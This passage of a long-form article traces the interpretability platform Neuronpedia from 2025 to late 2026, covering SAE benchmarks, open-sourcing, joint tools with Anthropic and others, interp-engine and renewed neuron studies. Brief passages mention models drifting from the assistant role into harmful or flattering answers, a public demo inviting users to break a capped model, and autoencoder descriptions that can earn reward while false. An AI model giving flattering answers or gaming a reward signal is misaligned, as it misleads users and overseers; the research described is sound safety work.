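|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model in words) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of extra training) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching Neuronpedia label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

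Difference-in-means, a very simple method, beat SAEs at both tasks. It averages the model's activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

Wu and colleagues partly blame Neuronpedia's explanations, which often described particular words and missed more abstract ideas. The last two rows of the table support this for detection, since using labelled examples to choose features closed most of the gap. Doing so did not improve steering, so the explanations can't be the only problem.

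Neuronpedia nevertheless added AxBench, along with a way to search its "concepts" as an alternative to SAE features. Lin was then hosting both SAEs and a rival approach that had outperformed them, a possibility raised in the 2024 announcement.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited steering in *Steering LLMs?*. They used Stack Exchange posts, which users tag by topic, and paired SAE features with the tags whose posts activated them most selectively. With only the best pairs, SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Random features with Neuronpedia's labels did about as badly as in AxBench. The selected features did better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so choosing better features and labelling them better both helped. This test is easier than AxBench's because it starts from concepts that the SAE already captures well. Someone who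 needs a particular concept may find no good feature for it.

Other studies cast doubt on the scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose important parts they had fixed at random values or kept close to random. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with untrained models. A high explanation score on a Neuronpedia dashboard is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

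Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that much of the disagreement comes from comparing different tasks and baselines. In their view, a feature can be useful for controlling a model even if it wrongly describes how the model works, and SAEs can still help people explore when they don't know in advance what to look for. Neuronpedia's dashboards and search are best at supporting this kind of exploration.

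### Opening the code

On 31 March 2025, Lin released Neuronpedia's code and data for anyone to use, copy or change. The data came to more than 4 terabytes and covered 11 models, with over 60 million features and other concepts, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Lin had decided to do this two months earlier and had paused most new development to clean up and document the code.

The main reason for making Neuronpedia open source was that Lin's time had become the bottleneck. Each collaboration, such as the one on AxBench, required new functions, which Lin's side had to build and check with the researchers. With open code, researchers could write the technical parts themselves, and Lin could concentrate on the interface and on running it at scale. Others could also set up private copies for their own models or build new products. As a demonstration, Lin had the coding agent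 Claude Code build a small steering app from Neuronpedia's parts, using a single prompt. Lin thought the biggest risk was that the code might be too poorly documented or organised for others to use, and expected to keep doing most of the work on collaborations in the near term.

The announcement also contains Lin's fullest argument for the work. They wrote that interpretability is unsolved and that anyone who claims otherwise is selling something or misinformed. Advanced AI might be naturally friendly to people, they argued, but there is no benefit in assuming so. If understanding AI better raised the chance of a good outcome by even 0.01 per cent, the expected gain would be "many, many current and future lives".

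If a bad outcome would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives on average, before counting future generations. But the 0.01 per cent is an illustration, and Lin gives no evidence that Neuronpedia has an effect of that size. The argument also assumes that the effect is positive. Karvonen, Lin and their colleagues acknowledged in the SAEBench paper that insights from interpretability could speed up AI development in general, with risks as well as benefits. Even if the gain is real, Lin's argument is only a reason to try interpretability, because the same money and effort might achieve more in another area of AI safety.

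## Work with AI laboratories and Lin's present role, April 2025 to December 2026

Two months after Lin open-sourced Neuronpedia's code, the site had its first joint project with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had developed attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps a model takes to produce a particular next word. Each point is an active feature, and each line shows how much one feature contributed to another or to the output. The graphs are incomplete because they rely on transcoders, which imitate the model imperfectly.

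### Circuit Tracer and the joint article

According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the software that generates the graphs while in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, with Lin leading the work on the site and Curt Tigges leading the science.

The result, Circuit Tracer, let people use the method without writing code. Visitors could type some text, get a graph a few seconds later, and hover over any feature to read its explanation. Researchers could also upload graphs they had made by other methods. Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June, about two weeks after the release.

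Long, vague explanations are a nuisance in a crowded graph, so Lin's team also developed a new way to explain features. The older method, from OpenAI's 2023 research, showed an AI model the texts that activated a feature. The new one also shows it the tokens that the feature promotes and the tokens that come right after the strongest activations. For a feature that activates just before the number 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the explanation "citation numbers" with the older method and "say 8" with the new one. Lin warned that the new method might miss patterns that run across longer texts, but had not yet found a case. The post supports the method with a few chosen examples and no scores, so it doesn't show how often the new explanations are better.

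In August 2025, Neuronpedia published a joint article on this research by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research group EleutherAI. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. Four teams shared the work of building and comparing eleven types of transcoder. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) thought this would have been slower and more burdensome for one team. Eleven of the 18 authors, including Hanna and Tigges, are labelled "core contributor", while Lin is listed last, without the label.

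At the same time, Lin announced that users could now steer the features in a graph to test whether the graph was right. In Lin's example, the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then to the idea of a capital, then to Austin. Weakening the "capital" features changed the answer to Texas. Weakening the "Texas" features changed it to Albany, the capital of New York, as if the model were still producing a state capital but no longer had the information about which state. Adding a California feature produced Sacramento. Lin called the first two results "pretty strong evidence" for the graph, though not proof.

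### Assistant Axis and Gemma Scope 2

Neuronpedia announced two more collaborations in January 2026. The first involved Lu and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme, who had found a direction in a model's activations, the Assistant Axis, that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. A model that drifts from this role during a conversation is more likely to give harmful or flattering answers. Their remedy, activation capping, pulls the activations back only when they leave a normal range, whereas ordinary steering pushes on them all the time.

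Neuronpedia built a demonstration that compares a normal and a capped version of Meta's Llama 70B. Visitors can try to make the capped version misbehave and share the results. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), including Lin, wrote in the post *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the capped version was "not unbreakable" and wondered how easily people could break it.

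The second project was a sequel to Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind trained SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, and Neuronpedia made the dashboards, explanations and search for more than 64 million features across ten models. Neuronpedia was still adding dashboards and explanations for some models when it announced the release, and expected to finish by 14 February.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

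An SAE produces features that somebody still has to explain. Natural Language Autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues developed at Anthropic, translate activations directly into English. Each one is a pair of language models. The first writes a description of the activations on a token, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activations closely, so the description has to contain useful information.

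However, a false statement that helps the second model rebuild the activations can earn as much reward as a true one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) called the errors in the descriptions a significant shortcoming. They asked readers to contribute reliable tests that would be hard to game.

Neuronpedia added the method in May 2026, with a chat page and an API for two pairs that Anthropic had trained, one for a Gemma model and one for a Llama model. Lin and Chanin also tried giving the first model an SAE feature instead of ordinary activations, which the method was not designed for, and for some features it wrote a passable explanation. This could be cheaper than paying for a leading AI model to write one, but they didn't know why it worked and told readers to take it with "a massive block of salt".

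They had less success using the pair to score existing explanations. When the second model turned an explanation into activations, the result almost always matched the feature poorly, even if the explanation was reasonable. Comparing the explanation with the first model's text worked somewhat better.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's next method, the Jacobian lens, produces a list of words instead of a description. Gurnee and colleagues describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For any layer, the lens lists the words that the current activations make the model more likely to say, immediately or later. This can show some of the steps that a model works out without writing them down.

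To make a lens, researchers measure how a small change to each number in a layer would change the numbers in the model's final layer. A table of these effects is a Jacobian. They average the tables over many positions in 1,000 texts, to capture what an activation tends to make the model say in general and not just in one sentence. If *h* is the list of activations, *J* is the averaged table and *W* is the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores, then:

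word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model normally does before it scores words. The logit lens, an older method that leaves out *J*, works well in the last few layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, which represent information differently.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It works like this:

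1. Claude receives the prompt, which doesn't contain the word "spider". To answer, it has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs that animal has.
2. The researchers apply the lens to the activations partway through the model and sort the word scores. "Spider" appears near the top, although Claude's answer is just "8".
3. They then check whether Claude is using "spider" to get the answer. Each word has its own direction in the activations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activations contain 6 units of the "spider" direction and 1 unit of the "ant" direction. The researchers swap the two amounts by removing 5 units of "spider" and adding 5 of "ant", and leave everything else unchanged.
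4. The later layers run as usual, and Claude answers "6".

Visitors to Neuronpedia can ask Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a similar question. Qwen answers correctly without writing out its reasoning, and Neuronpedia reported that "spiders" was the top word in the lens. This shows the word was present in Qwen's activations. The swap in Claude is stronger evidence, because changing the animal also changed the number of legs in Claude's answer.

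Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps more widely on a simpler task, in which Claude thought of something in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping in a different item put that item among Claude's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. In its basic form, however, the lens can list only single-token words, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

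Neuronpedia built the public demonstration and provided ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which was Llama 70B. Its team also found that swaps in small models easily went too far unless users changed fewer layers. Other developers have used these lenses, including in *Jacobian Lens Playground*, which credits Anthropic for the method and Neuronpedia for the lenses.

### interp-engine

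Each of these demonstrations has to read or change a model's activations while the model runs. Programs that run models quickly for many users usually give little access to activations, while research libraries that give more access are much slower. Neuronpedia had been using several of these libraries, including NNsight, which other researchers maintain.

Lin released a replacement, interp-engine, on 31 August 2026. It normally runs on vLLM, a fast open-source program for serving language models. Standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, but interp-engine lets researchers read or change activations at 34 places, which have the same names in every model. An experiment written for GPT-2 should therefore need fewer changes to run on Gemma 4.

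In *Introducing*, Lin (2026) compared interp-engine with Transformers, a widely used library from the company Hugging Face. For large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, interp-engine could process over 40 times as much text in the same time. In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on that model, it produced the same output about seven times faster. The sevenfold figure is probably closer to what one visitor would notice, since the 40-fold figure measures total capacity. Both are Lin's own measurements, but the full results are public.

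Lin also checked the output for more than 50 models against other software and published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks. The comparison exposed errors in some of the other programs. According to Lin, the extra speed allows Neuronpedia to host larger models and let people use them more. According to the post, Lin built interp-engine with "carefully directed and validated AI assistance" but wrote the announcement without AI.

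### The return to neurons

On 9 November 2026, Lin's site returned to the individual neurons it had started with. In *"Neuron"pedia and ICA Lens*, a post on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations, compared with about 3,000 that players wrote during the game's beta. If each explanation covers a different neuron in the new collection, about 15 per cent of the neurons have one.

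*ICA Lens*, the second tool in the title, uses independent component analysis, an established statistical method, to find directions that respond selectively to particular words or topics. Like the first tool, it does not require training a large SAE.

Researchers had begun to question the case against neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata, who had helped lead OpenAI's 2023 study of neurons and now works at Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its early evidence. He estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The 2023 study had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

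Cammarata thinks many neurons that look polysemantic have grown outwards from one idea. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary checks and depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Goodfire published a more detailed study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the day after Neuronpedia's post. Tigges, the first author, had led the science at Decode Research when Circuit Tracer came out. The team removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time a Qwen model ran, and the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. If a few strong activations largely determine a model's predictions, researchers have much less to explain.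 AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would activate on a passage. However, the test compared passages that activated the neuron with random text, which is easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the result about weak activations held for other models. The study allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss in 23 open models. The Qwen model in Goodfire's study had needed about 8 per cent of its neurons, but the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5 per cent and the smallest 37.9 per cent. Although the share was smaller in the largest Gemma model, it needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token. Larger models may therefore be harder to explain neuron by neuron, even if each neuron is clear.

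In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responds to two subjects that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. This supports the commenter who told Lin in 2023 that the texts activating a neuron only partly explain its function.

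In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as methods that need extra training. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, though better than a keyword search.

### Lin's role and colleagues

Neuronpedia's home page still names Lin as its creator. Its terms of use, last updated in January 2025, call Lin the "primary contributor" and Decode Research the operator. They still list Ashgro as the fiscal sponsor, which lets the project receive donations without becoming a charity itself. The work on interp-engine suggests that Lin is still the main contributor, and Lin had announced no change of role by early December 2026.

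The group around Lin has changed more. Joseph Bloom left for the UK AI Security Institute but still suggests improvements, including one that Lin and David Chanin added to the Natural Language Autoencoder page in May 2026. Tigges is now at Goodfire. Chanin now develops SAELens and has trained many of the SAEs on the site. Michael Hanna maintains the circuit-tracing software and has extended it to more models. Chanin and Hanna regularly write Neuronpedia's updates with Lin.

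### Independence from Anthropic

Neuronpedia's home page lists Anthropic as a supporter, along with Open Philanthropy and several of the site's earlier funders. The page gives no amounts, so it isn't clear how much Neuronpedia depends on any of them. Anthropic and its fellows supplied five of the nine releases featured on the home page in autumn 2026: Circuit Tracer, Assistant Axis, Natural Language Autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and HeadVis, a tool for exploring how models move information between tokens.

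These ties could influence which methods Neuronpedia promotes or how openly it discusses their faults. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has tried to influence these choices, and Lin and Chanin were frank about the errors in Natural Language Autoencoders. Anthropic releases code for many of its methods, which makes them easier to host and may explain some of Anthropic's prominence on Neuronpedia.

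The full list of releases is more varied. Only one of the 26 that are not featured comes from Anthropic's fellows, and the others include work by OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Stanford. One of these, AxBench, found that SAEs performed poorly compared with simpler methods. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced projects with OpenAI and with OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in China that had extended Anthropic's circuit tracing.

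The open licence also offers some protection. If Neuronpedia began to favour a funder, other people could copy its code and data and start a rival site, although they would have to pay for the computers. But the licence doesn't give outsiders access to Claude, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Visitors can use Neuronpedia to test Anthropic's methods on models with released weights, such as Gemma, Llama or Qwen, but they cannot repeat the spider experiment on the model Anthropic used.
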